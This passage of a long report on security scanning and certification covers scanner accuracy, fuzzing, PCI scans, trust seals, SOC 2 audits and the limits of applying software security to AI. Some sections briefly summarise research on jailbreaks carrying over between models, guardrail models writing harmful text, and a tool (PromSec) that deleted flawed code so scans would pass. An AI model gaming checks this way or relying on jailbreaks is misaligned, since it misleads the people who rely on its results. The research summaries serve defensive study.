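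Price was a poor guide to quality. A £125 tool scored 13 and a $10,000 tool scored 4 on the researchers' scale, which gave more points for flaws that were harder to find. The test covered only one site and the scanners date from 2009, so the scores mean little now. The coupon is still a good example of a deep flaw, and a bank's rule about refunds would pose the same problem for an AI scan.

*A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* (Austin, Holmgreen and Williams, 2013) compared scanners with manual testing on three electronic health record systems in real use. It covered four methods: exploratory testing, in which testers followed their own hunches; systematic testing, in which they worked through a prepared list of test cases; automated penetration testing with a web scanner; and static analysis. Systematic testing found the most design flaws,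 such as a missing login check, and static analysis found the most coding errors. The methods found largely different flaws.

Automated penetration testing found the most flaws per hour, although the researchers counted only the time they spent reviewing possible flaws, not setting up the tools. Static analysis required a lot of reviewing. Of the 2,315 alerts static analysis produced on one of the three systems, 2,265 were false.

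Researchers and students at North Carolina State University later applied the same four methods to OpenMRS, another medical records system:

| Method | Flaws found | More severe flaws | Found by no other method | Flaws per hour (student teams) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Exploratory manual testing | 185 | 165 | 157 | 2.22 |
| Systematic manual testing | 37 | 32 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Web scanners | 23 | 17 | 13 | 0.55 |
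| Static analysis | 823 | 142 | 822 | 1.17 |

Static analysis found by far the most flaws, but more than four in five were minor. Exploratory testing found the largest number of severe flaws. Sixty-two students did this testing, which inflates the total, but it also found the most flaws per hour. The methods found mostly different flaws, and only one of the 823 found by static analysis was also found by another method. A company that dropped either static analysis or exploratory testing would have missed most of the flaws that method found.

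The web scanners went from fastest in the earlier comparison to slowest in this one, probably in large part because the two studies counted flaws differently. On OpenMRS, the scanners produced 787 correct alerts for only 23 separate flaws, or about 34 alerts per flaw. The earlier team seems to have counted each correct alert as a flaw. The 62,000 vulnerabilities that AISI reported from its agent red-teaming exercise may need a similar correction for duplicates.

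On OpenMRS, 91% of the alerts from one of the two web scanners were false. Nearly all of these came from a single rule about file paths, and without it about two thirds of the scanner's alerts would have been correct. Someone who knew the application could have switched the rule off in minutes, but a customer using the default settings would have had about 2,600 false alarms to read.

Static analysis also misses many flaws that turn out to matter. Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers for Vulnerability Detection*, tested six analyzers on 192 publicly recorded flaws in 27 real projects. The tools missed between 47% and 80% of the flaws. Combining several tools helped but still left at least 30% undetected.

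### Language models as scanners

Most of these tools match code or responses against rules that people wrote in advance. Language models can read a program more as a human reviewer would, by following user input from one file to another. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) compared the two approaches on 26 small Python applications that contain deliberate flaws for teaching and competitions. Pellew and Raza hand-labelled 676 flaws and 120 pieces of code that look dangerous but are safe. The table shows six of the 15 scanners they tested.

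| Scanner | Type | Share of flaws found | Share of alerts that were correct | Cost per 100,000 lines |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Semgrep | Rules | 17.5% | 20.5% | Varies |
| SonarQube | Rules | 6.5% | 61.1% | Varies |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General language model | 49.8% | 78.5% | $83 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | General language model | 26.3% | 92.7% | $84 |
| SecLab Taskflow Agent | Built for security | 7.7% | 60.5% | $125 |
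| Kolega.Dev | Built for security | 80.9% | 38.8% | $25 |

The models' advantage was greatest where a scanner has to follow data through the program. The general models found 95% of the database injection flaws, while the rule-based tools found 32%.

Pellew and Raza work for Kolega.Dev, and their product ranks first on their main measure, which gives nine times as much weight to finding flaws as to avoiding false alarms. With equal weights, Kolega.Dev drops to sixth, behind five general models, but the paper claims that security-specific tools beat general models under every weighting. The weighting matters to a buyer because Kolega.Dev raised roughly 860 false alarms, judging from the percentages, compared with about 90 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A hospital with a full-time security team might accept the extra false alarms in return for finding 30 percentage points more of the flaws, but a two-person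 start-up probably couldn't.

The SecLab agent, which GitHub's security researchers built, scored low partly because it is designed to pick three to five likely threats in each application and investigate those in detail. It therefore never looks for many of the flaws on the list. A broader search will score higher on a benchmark that counts flaws, even if the few flaws that a deep search finds are the ones an attacker would use.

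The test applications are also easier to scan than most real software. They are public, so the models may have seen them, or articles explaining their flaws, during training. They also contain about one flaw for every 30 lines of code. Flaws are much rarer in ordinary software, so a larger share of the same scanner's alarms would probably be false there. The gap between language models and rules is still wide enough to take seriously, and developers have released stronger models since.

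### Three scanners, three scores

A scanner's report can depend more on the scanner than on the code. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, had a small language model write programs for 1,140 tasks, using a technique intended to make its code safer. They then ran three popular static analyzers on the results. The security score is the share of programs in which the analyzer found no flaw:

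| Analyzer | Security score | Programs flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| CodeQL | 0.99 | 14 |
| Bandit | 0.75 | 287 |
| Bearer | 0.65 | 395 |

Part of the disagreement comes from what each tool looks for. For example, Bearer reported weak cryptography 200 times, while CodeQL reported very few flaws of any kind. A developer who used only CodeQL would think the code had almost no flaws.

To find out which analyzer was right, the researchers manually checked a sample of programs from a different model. They say they drew 44, but their results account for only 42, of which 21 had flaws. CodeQL missed 19 of the 21, Bandit missed 18 and Bearer missed 12. CodeQL therefore passed 40 of the 42 programs, or 95%, when only 50% were free of flaws. A positive control would expose this kind of error. The sample is small, but there are too many misses to be explained by chance.

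Two language models had the opposite problem. Llama 3.3 flagged all 42 programs, so it caught every flaw, but its verdicts were useless for telling flawed programs from sound ones. Qwen2.5 missed one flaw and raised 18 false alarms. Both are old models, and Dai and colleagues only asked them for a verdict, while Pellew and Raza let newer models search the files and run commands.

A program can also score well and be useless, just like a chatbot that refuses everything. PromSec, one of the techniques that Dai and colleagues tested, rewrites code repeatedly until a scanner reports no flaws. With one model, it turned 63 programs that worked but had a flaw into programs that passed the scanners and no longer worked. In 92% of these cases, it had removed the flawed code instead of fixing it.

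### Whether anyone fixes the findings

Many developers use scanners. Lipp and colleagues cite a study of 168,214 open-source projects in which 77% used at least one static analyzer. But a scanner makes software safer only if someone acts on its alerts, and whether they do depends a good deal on when and how the alerts arrive.

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways the company tried delivering the same kind of analysis. Engineers fixed essentially none of the bugs when they received them as lists to work through separately from their normal tasks. When the analyzer instead commented on each code change during peer review, they fixed about 70% of the bugs it reported.

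The difference makes sense, because an engineer who has just written some code still remembers how it works and is obviously the person to fix it. With an old bug, someone first has to work out who is responsible, and that person has to stop other work and relearn the code. But the comparison wasn't a controlled experiment. Bugs on the lists were in code already running, perhaps without causing trouble, so engineers may have had good reason to ignore some. Even so, a difference between 0% and 70% suggests a company could gain more by changing when its scans run than by buying a better scanner. Microsoft's AI scan can also run after every software change, but somebody has to receive the result and have time to act on it.

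Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) explains that an engineer could easily have hundreds of tasks waiting, many of them created by automated tools. Important warnings got lost among trivial ones, and engineers sometimes spent hours investigating a problem that didn't exist. Adding another scanner could reduce the number of serious flaws that engineers fix, if its false alarms take up time they would have spent on those flaws.

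Coverity, which sold a static analysis tool, usually chose to raise fewer false alarms even if that meant finding fewer bugs. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010), Bessey, Block and colleagues recall that when more than about 30% of a tool's alerts were false, users started to ignore the tool, and then ignored its correct alerts too. Somebody at the customer's company had also usually pushed for the purchase, and every false alarm gave that person's rivals something to complain about.

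Coverity's customers resisted upgrades that found more bugs. They wanted the same results from one run to the next, even after they had changed their code and Coverity had changed the tool. A team that had spent months reducing its list of bugs didn't want a new version to make the list longer. Coverity therefore tried to keep the change in results below 5% per release, and ruled out some promising methods because they would have made the results less predictable.

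This gives sellers a reason to hold back improvements. A company that sells AI scans faces a similar choice when it considers adding new attacks, because a customer whose attack success rate rises from 2% to 10% after an update may blame the scanner. F5 issues new attack packs anyway, so sellers can resist this pressure, but a seller that wants to keep customers happy may choose to keep its scan stable rather than make it more thorough.

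Customers may also be satisfied with less testing than they could get. In a dissertation on methods of finding flaws, Elder (2024) concludes that using more methods can improve results, but that practitioners often consider a lower baseline good enough. Some avoid a method simply because it is hard to apply.

### Free scanning on a large scale

Free scanning can help software projects that could not otherwise afford it. In 2006, Coverity began scanning open-source projects for free, with support from the US Department of Homeland Security. It analysed more than 250 projects and ran its tool over 14,000 times. Coverity reported that the number of defects per thousand lines of code fell by 16% in two years.

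Developers clearly fixed some of the bugs they were shown. But Coverity measured the improvement with the same tool that had found the bugs, so the 16% figure doesn't cover flaws the tool couldn't detect. Defect density would also fall if a project added a lot of clean code and fixed nothing. Without a group of similar projects that Coverity hadn't scanned, nobody can tell how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

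Google's OSS-Fuzz is larger and has better evidence behind it. Google started it in 2016 in response to Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that exposed data on a large share of the world's web servers. Maintainers of an open-source project write small programs, called harnesses, that pass inputs to parts of their code. Google fuzzes those parts continuously on its own computers and sends the maintainers a private report when something crashes. By May 2025, according to the project's own documentation, OSS-Fuzz had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects.

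These numbers are impressive, and a crash is much harder to dispute than a static analyzer's warning, because maintainers receive the input that caused it and can rerun it. Unpaid volunteers who maintain a widely used library could hardly have paid for years of continuous testing. For shallow flaws in particular, OSS-Fuzz is probably the best argument for making security tests free and automatic.

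Fuzzing's main weakness is that it can only reach code that a harness calls. Google estimated in 2023 that fuzzing covered about 30% of the code in the average OSS-Fuzz project. *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) describes how Google used language models to write new harnesses, which led to the discovery of 26 vulnerabilities. One was in OpenSSL, whose Heartbleed flaw had inspired OSS-Fuzz. This vulnerability had probably been there for two decades, and the existing harnesses could not have found it however long they ran. OpenSSL's developers rated it as low in severity, so it was less serious than Heartbleed. But a maintainer could easily have mistaken years of fuzzing without a crash for evidence that the unreached code was safe.

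Fuzzing also needs a clear signal of failure. A program that writes outside its assigned memory usually triggers an error the fuzzer can detect, but one that accepts the same coupon twice keeps running normally. To catch the coupon bug, the maintainers would have to write a rule against reuse and tell the fuzzer to check it.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) offers organizations free scans of their internet-facing computers for known flaws and unsafe settings, and sends them weekly reports. Between August 2022 and August 2024, 7,791 organizations that run critical infrastructure, such as water and power utilities, were enrolled. CISA says that participants typically reduce their risk and exposure by 40% within a year, and that most see improvements in the first 90 days.

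Like Coverity's 16%, this figure comes from the organization that provides the scans and has no comparison group. The utilities that signed up may have been more willing to fix things than those that didn't, and some would have installed the missing updates later anyway. The result is plausible because these flaws can usually be fixed by installing an update that somebody else has already written. The scan doesn't test whether an attacker could talk an employee into handing over a password or exploit a weakness in custom software for the utility's pumps.

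### Why each new bug costs more

Even if free scanning finds thousands of bugs, ten times as much scanning usually won't find many more, according to *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (Böhme and Falk, 2020). Böhme and Falk ran two fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Twice as many machines found the same bugs in half the time, but finding a steadily growing number of new bugs within a fixed time required exponentially more machines.

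The reason is a matter of probability. Suppose a random input triggers bug *i* with probability *pᵢ*. The chance that *n* inputs all miss the bug is (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ, as with a clean AI scan, so the expected number of different bugs found is

*S*(*n*) = Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ]

Easy bugs have a high *pᵢ* and turn up almost at once. After that, further inputs mostly trigger the same bugs again, and the remaining bugs are much rarer.

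For example, suppose one input in 1,000 triggers a program's first bug, one in 2,000 triggers the second, one in 4,000 the third, and so on. A machine that tests a million inputs a day would find about 11 bugs on its first day. Two machines would find about 12, and finding 21 in a day would take 1,024 machines. Each doubling of the number of machines adds only one bug to the day's total, but two machines would find the first 11 in half a day.

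Real bugs aren't spaced so neatly, so finding the next one won't always take twice as much computing. But Böhme and Falk's measurements show the same general pattern, even on the assumption that adding machines creates no overhead. This explains why automated testing can be excellent for catching old bugs that have come back, yet need a great deal of computing to find new ones. It also means attackers with modest resources can find most of the bugs that a well-funded defender finds with the same tool, as long as the defender hasn't fixed them.

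The calculation holds for one fuzzer with one set of harnesses, but a better method changes the probabilities. The OpenSSL flaw had a *pᵢ* of zero under the old harnesses, so running them on a thousand extra machines would not have found it. A new harness made it possible to find. Spending money on a different kind of search can therefore find more flaws than spending the same amount on repeating the old one.

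### Automated searches that go deep

In 2026, some of the most serious discoveries came from a different kind of search. On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after auditing PHP with models from OpenAI and Google, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Many people had studied PHP's code over three decades, and OSS-Fuzz was already testing it.

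Repairing the flaws quickly mattered as much as finding them, because word of them leaked early and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before websites could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass exploitation.

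Models did much of the searching in these audits, but the audits had little in common with a default scan. Researchers chose an important target, directed capable models at it and reported what they found to people who could fix it. At the $83 per 100,000 lines that Pellew and Raza recorded for Claude Sonnet 4.6, one pass over a million lines would cost only $830. But a serious audit may need many passes, and then somebody has to confirm each suspected flaw. About one in five of Sonnet 4.6's alerts was false, even on teaching applications full of deliberate flaws.

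## What happened when passing a scan became a certificate?

A developer can check a scan result against the code, but outsiders usually can't. A bank that wants to know whether an online shop protects card numbers, or a shopper deciding whether to trust a website, often sees only that the site passed. Banks, shoppers and business customers have relied on such passes for about two decades, and researchers have tested how reliable some of them were.

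### Scans that shops must pass

Visa, Mastercard and three other card brands set up the Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council, which writes the security rules for everyone who handles card details. A shop has to show its card-processing bank that it follows these rules.

Every quarter, a scanning company approved by the council probes the shop's systems over the internet. The company should refuse to certify a shop with any flaw that scores 4 or more on a ten-point severity scale, or any other flaw the rules forbid. The shop fixes what the scan found and orders another scan, until it passes. It also fills in a questionnaire about its own security. An auditor must visit shops that handle more than six million card transactions a year, and may have to visit those with more than one million. Smaller shops, the great majority, need only the scan and the questionnaire.

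The scan can confirm very little of what a shop says about itself. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, found that a scanner could check the answers to 31 of the 340 questions in the most detailed questionnaire. Most of the others concern company policies, such as who can physically reach the stored card data. A shop that lies in its answers seems to face no direct legal penalty, although a card brand may fine it after a breach.

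To test the scanners, the researchers built a working online shop with 35 flaws, 29 of which a scanner could in principle detect from outside. They bought scans or used free trials, as an ordinary customer would. They fixed only what each scan required and rescanned until they had a certificate, then counted the remaining flaws.

| Scanner | Approved by the council | Price per year | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left in the certified shop |
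|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 | 21 | 7 |
| 1 and 4 (same engine) | Yes | $2,995 and $495 | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | No | $236 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | No | $804 | 7 | 25 |

All six scanners certified a shop that still had serious flaws. None reported that customers could log in over an unencrypted connection, or that the login pages were open to SQL injection, the kind of flaw that got Mandiant's testers into a bank's database. Each scanner had sent between 24,000 and 147,000 requests, so a long list of attempted attacks did not mean the test was thorough.

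Some flaws remained even though the scanners had found them, so better detection would not have helped. Every scanner detected that the shop's database accepted connections from the internet, which should mean automatic failure under the council's guidelines. Only two of the six required the researchers to fix it. The other four listed it as minor and issued the certificate. The paper's abstract states that none of the six scanners followed the guidelines, but the body puts the number at five, apparently leaving out Scanner 2.

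Scanner 2 also shows that certification can do some good. To pass its scan, the researchers had to remove most of the flaws they had planted, which would have made a real shop much safer. They also had to rewrite a harmless currency-switching feature that the scanner had wrongly flagged as SQL injection. A shop owner who could get an easier certificate for $250 might not have done either.

Rahaman and colleagues then looked at 1,203 real websites that took card payments in May 2019. They couldn't attack live shops, so they ran 17 gentle checks on each. They found that 86% of the sites had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification, and 43% had two or more. The most common one, on 63% of sites, was loading code from another website without checking that nobody had altered it. A criminal who tampered with that code could steal card details, but would have to break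 into the other website first. More immediate dangers were rarer, with about 14% of sites failing to move visitors to an encrypted connection and 5% exposing a database to the internet.

The 86% figure is less damning than it looks because the researchers assumed, but could not confirm, that these shops had passed their scans. The assumption is reasonable, since banks require a pass. But some shops may have picked up a flaw after their last quarterly scan, and some banks may not have read the reports. The researchers doubt that anyone can properly screen millions of reports and questionnaires by hand every quarter.

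The council took the findings seriously and passed the paper to the companies that run the test sites it uses to approve scanning companies. It told the researchers that it keeps changing the tests so that scanning companies can't learn the answers, and that it warns or removes those companies when customers complain. Relying on complaints is a weak safeguard, because customers who get an easy pass have little reason to complain.

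Critics had seen the same problem much earlier. Vaas (2007), in *Security Experts*, quoted Jeremiah Grossman, the founder of a web security company, who said the system seemed "set up not to find vulnerabilities". Grossman sold a competing service, but scanning companies do have an incentive to be lenient. A strict scanner takes more of its customers' time and may lose them to a lenient one, while the cardholders who would benefit from strictness don't choose the scanner.

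Even when a company passes a scan honestly, the result covers only what the scan can reach. In 2013, criminals stole the details of 40 million payment cards from Target, an American retailer that had been marked as compliant. The cause was insecure practices inside Target's network, which an external scan doesn't check.

### Seals for shoppers

A trust seal is a small picture on a website, often with a well-known security company's logo, indicating that the company has checked the site. Seals are meant to increase sales, and their sellers advertise gains of 5% to 20%. Unlike the card industry's scan, a seal is voluntary.

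*Clubbing Seals*, a 2014 paper by Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, examined ten sellers of security seals, which cost between $84 and $2,388 a year. The sellers scanned their customers' sites automatically, usually every day or every week. Customers whose sites failed typically had a few days to fix the problem. If they didn't, most sellers made the seal invisible, so shoppers couldn't tell a site that had failed from one that had never bought a seal. Norton Secured, one of the best-known seals, stayed on display even when the scan had found flaws.

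The researchers set up a shop with twelve flaws and got seals from eight sellers. The best seller found five of the eleven flaws it claimed to look for, and two found none. Those two had only run general tools that list a server's open connections and look for certain files, which can't detect most flaws in a web application. Three ordinary web scanners did as well as the best seller or slightly better, so the sellers were not using the best automated tools available.

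The researchers also asked 1,000 websites with seals for permission to attack them by hand, and nine agreed. In no more than eight hours per site, they found severe flaws in seven of them. Four of the nine were shops, and at three of these the testers could order goods at any price they chose. They found one flaw by accident, when the contact form of a shop with a seal returned a database error in response to their request for permission. Their message contained the word "don't", and the form treated the apostrophe as part of a database command.

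Nine volunteers are too few to support an estimate for all sealed sites, and owners who agree to such a test may differ from those who ignore the request. But the result shows what a buyer can lose when a seller presents a scan as a penetration test. Both produce a report listing flaws, and a buyer who can't judge the work may not notice that nobody logged in, filled a shopping basket and tried to change the price. It is safest for the buyer to ask what the tester did by hand. HiltLock at least states plainly before the sale that no human takes part in its AI scan.

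The seals could also help attackers. Over two months, Van Goethem and colleagues saw the seals on 333 websites disappear or reappear. A shopper wouldn't notice a missing seal, but a criminal could write a program to watch for them and attack those sites first. The criminal could even buy a seal, record the seller's test messages and send them to a site that had failed its scan to find out what was wrong with it.

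### Why the worst sites may want the seal most

A lax certificate can mislead people, because the sites that choose to get it may be less trustworthy than the rest. Economists call this adverse selection. It happens when dubious sites gain more from the certificate than honest ones do and the check fails to keep enough of them out.

Suppose there are 1,000 websites, of which 900 are honest and 100 dubious. Many honest sites already have loyal customers and gain little from a seal, so only 10% of them apply. Dubious sites need the seal to win visitors' trust, so 30% of them apply. If the seller accepts everyone, 90 honest and 30 dubious sites get the seal. A quarter of the sites with seals are then dubious, compared with 8% of those without, so visitors would be safer choosing sites without one.

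More generally, a certificate is a bad sign whenever

*a*₁ × *t*₁ > *a*₀ × *t*₀

where *a*₁ and *a*₀ are the chances that a dubious site and an honest site apply, and *t*₁ and *t*₀ are the chances that they pass. A stricter check lowers *t*₁. If the seller in the example turned away nine out of ten dubious applicants, only 3% of sealed sites would be dubious and the seal would be worth having.

The seller of a certificate may not want to turn away untrustworthy sites. Edelman, in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, points out that tough rules are unlikely when a seller earns money from each certificate and nothing from a rejection. If visitors then learn to distrust the lax seal, the remaining honest sites may decide it is no longer worth the fee and stop paying for it.

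Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results*, found this pattern in real data. The study checked sites certified by TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of privacy seals, against independent safety ratings. Certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. This means that the seal was attracting untrustworthy sites and TRUSTe was not filtering them out. It doesn't mean that most certified sites were untrustworthy, or that the seal had made any of them worse.

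*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, an earlier version of Edelman's study, found that the difference between certified and uncertified sites remained when the comparison covered only complex commercial sites. This answers the possible objection that certified sites tend to be businesses that collect personal details, and so have more chances to misbehave than a hobbyist's home page. The paper also contrasts TRUSTe with BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, and the contrast shows that adverse selection isn't inevitable.

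TRUSTe (2006) had rejected the conclusion in September 2006, after Edelman first posted the study online. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn its certificate and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman. In the example above, rejecting 12% of the 120 applicants would remove about 14 sites. Even if all 14 were dubious, 15% of the sealed sites would still be dubious, compared with 9% of the others. The required changes are a stronger argument for TRUSTe, since they may have improved sites that were still worse than average.

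Van Goethem and colleagues matched 2,238 sites with security seals to 2,238 sites of the same kind and similar popularity without them, then checked each for nine signs of good or bad security practice. Only three signs differed by more than chance would explain. Sites with seals were more likely to protect their cookies from theft by malicious scripts (42% against 30%). Sites without seals more often used two other protections, including a defence against forged requests (12% against 6%). The sites with seals were apparently neither the best secured nor the worst, so shoppers had no good reason to pay attention to the seals.

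### When software collects the evidence

Business customers use a more elaborate certificate called a SOC 2 report, which a company often asks for before it lets a software supplier store its data. In the report, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on the supplier's controls, which are routine precautions such as cancelling the accounts of employees who leave. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Neither type guarantees that an attacker couldn't get in.

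Gathering the evidence used to be tedious. A supplier bought a tool to track its controls, hired a consultant to prepare, and then met an auditor who often rejected half of the supplier's evidence, according to YesPress' *Thoropass*, a flattering company profile. Thoropass and its competitors sell software that connects to a supplier's systems, collects the records automatically and reuses them for several standards. Thoropass also owns the accounting firm that carries out the audit, and its customers report finishing up to 60% faster.

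Much of this is an improvement. Software can check every departed employee's account, while an auditor might check only a sample. But the audit is useful only if an independent person decides whether the evidence is genuine and sufficient, and a company that advertises speed has a reason to make that step as short as possible.

The start-up Delve faces allegations that this step hardly took place. Two MIT dropouts founded the company in 2023, and it reached a valuation of $300 million with backing from the start-up investor Y Combinator, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). On 18 March 2026, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver published *Delve* (2026), a long post alleging that the company produced fake evidence, wrote conclusions that audit firms merely approved, and told clients they were fully compliant after skipping major requirements.

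WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* treats the allegations as established and adds that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical and shared a typo. If so, somebody was copying text on a large scale, but that alone doesn't prove fraud, because audit reports contain a lot of standard wording. It would be much more serious if the identical passages included results of tests that an auditor was supposed to run separately for each client.

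Delve denied the allegations. Its co-founder Karun Kaushik called them "falsified" and "AI-generated" on 22 March, according to a timeline from Infinity Compliance. AIChief reports that the company said it supplied only draft templates, as its competitors do, and that customers could choose their own auditor or use one from its network. A week later Kaushik compared Delve to tax software, which helps people fill in a return but doesn't approve it, and said Delve had never signed an audit report. On 3 April the company said a malicious actor posing as a customer had breached its systems.

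By 4 April, Y Combinator and Delve had parted ways. Delve was dropping audit firms it considered substandard and offering its customers free new audits and penetration tests, according to a news summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's news service. Kaushik admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. He was conceding that some customers may have had poor audits, but not that Delve had fabricated anything. That central allegation was still in dispute in April.

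The tax software comparison explains Delve's legal position better than it answers the criticism. Taxpayers don't normally choose their tax inspector from a list supplied by the software company, but Delve's customers could choose their auditor that way. An audit firm that depends on a software company for clients may be reluctant to delay those clients' reports.

The people who relied on the reports had little chance of spotting a problem, since a careless report looks much like a careful one. According to Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*, some of Delve's clients were moving to other suppliers within days of the post, but that may not be enough to protect them. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the reports turn out to be flawed, legal liability may fall on the companies that relied on them. A start-up that bought a quick report could have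 unknowingly given its own customers false assurances.

### Changing who pays the auditor

Card scanners, seal sellers and many auditors have the same conflict of interest, because the company they examine chooses and pays them. The best evidence that this conflict can be fixed comes from factories in India. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. An auditor needed a new licence every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose the licence for false reporting.

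In practice, plants could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, which was less than it usually cost to take the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They left about half of the plants under the old system and put the rest under new rules with four parts:

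- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant couldn't choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent technicians made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the technicians'.

Under the old system, auditors reported a plant as within the legal limit in 29% of audits when the repeat measurement showed that it wasn't. Many of these false readings fell just below the limit, where they would pass without looking suspiciously good. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Auditors who worked in both groups at the same time also reported more truthfully for the plants under the new rules, so the improvement came mostly from the rules rather than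 from better auditors.

The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants risked the most from an honest report. The drop in pollution matters more than the accuracy of the paperwork, and it depended on a regulator that would act on a bad result.

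Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so they can't say which were necessary. They have some evidence, though not from the random assignment, that paying for accuracy helped by itself. They also caution that the results may not carry over to other industries.

Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure smoke and waste water but had a reason not to report what they found. The card scanners that noticed an exposed database and certified the shop anyway had a similar problem, and assigning them at random and paying them from a central fund might well have changed their behaviour. But none of the scanners could find the SQL injection in the login pages, so those rules would have produced honest reports that still missed it. The council's test sites are the better remedy for that kind of failure, provided they contain the flaws that matter.

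A company that wants to show its customers a clean AI scan can also get one by rerunning the scan, even without a lenient examiner. An application that fails on 5% of attack goals has a 13% chance of passing a 40-goal scan with no failures. If the company runs ten such scans, each with fresh goals, it has a 75% chance of getting at least one clean report. Repeat measurements could expose this, as they did in Gujarat, but only if the technicians can test the same version of the application as the company did. A customer who can't arrange that should at least ask how many scans the company ran and see all the results.

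## How far does the comparison with software hold?

The record of software scans is a good guide to AI scans only if AI flaws behave like software flaws. Majumdar and colleagues, who want AI red teams to learn from computer security, caution that security practices may not carry over, because AI systems are probabilistic and depend heavily on the people and organizations around them. Most of the differences make cheap scans less useful for AI than for software, but at least one makes them more useful.

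### Repairing a flaw

A programmer can usually fix a flaw like the SQL injection in the bank's server in one place. Once the application passes a visitor's text to the database as plain data, the database won't run it as a command, however the attacker words it. Such repairs are also getting easier. In July 2026, the CVE Program (2026), which assigns identification numbers to publicly known software flaws, held a forum on AI and vulnerabilities. A speaker from the bank Capital One said that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes under discussion needed no human changes, although people still reviewed them.

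No single line of code makes a language model answer a forbidden question. The developer can retrain the model to refuse more often, but customers can't make the developer do that. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro without modification.

Customers can add their own guardrail, such as a content filter. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) tested eight types of known attack against several filters, and far fewer got through than the success rates published for bare models suggest. The filters could even detect Crescendo, though attacks that disguise the meaning of a request got through more often.

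A guardrail can also fail in new ways. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models, which are language models trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe. Two of them sometimes wrote the harmful material instead of labelling the prompt, including complete disinformation articles. Users don't normally see a guardrail's output, so the more likely problem is that the application gets no label and has to handle the prompt without one.

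Repeating an attack after a repair proves less for AI than for software. If a developer fixes an SQL injection vulnerability and the same attack then fails, they can be fairly confident the fix works. After adding a guardrail to an AI system, they also need to try rewordings of the attack and check whether the guardrail now blocks ordinary requests too.

### Naming a flaw

When a software flaw has a CVE number, users can check whether their version has it without attacking anything. For example, CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident centre, has a record in its *Common Weakness Enumeration* of a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a code-hosting platform. A company running version 17.7.3 can see from the record that its version has the flaw and 17.7.4 doesn't. Dependency alerts and CISA's free scans rely on this kind of lookup.

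The GitLab flaw was in an application, where CVE records work well. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), a working group on AI emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that models should almost never get CVE numbers, because a number should identify a discrete, fixable weakness, whereas jailbreaks exploit the way all models work. NVIDIA makes one exception, for models with a backdoor planted by poisoning their training data.

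NVIDIA is right that a record stating "models can be jailbroken" would help nobody. Its argument is weaker for particular jailbreaks. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that some models resist attacks that break others, so customers could use a record of which jailbreaks work on which models. NVIDIA also publishes its own models, so it has an interest in where the numbers go.

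Nobody keeps a public, numbered record of AI flaws on a useful scale. The AI Vulnerability Database assigns numbers to AI flaws, but *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted only 40 public entries, all from 2022 and 2023. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes that developers number the safety hazards in their own systems, but acknowledges that overlapping numbers could cause confusion.

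*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and concluded that AI is "decades behind" software. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields and sorted flaws in incompatible ways. Most recorded only a model's name, although developers said they also needed its version and how the user had accessed it. Longpre and colleagues built a single form that can send one report to many developers and databases, but they haven't yet measured whether it speeds up repairs.

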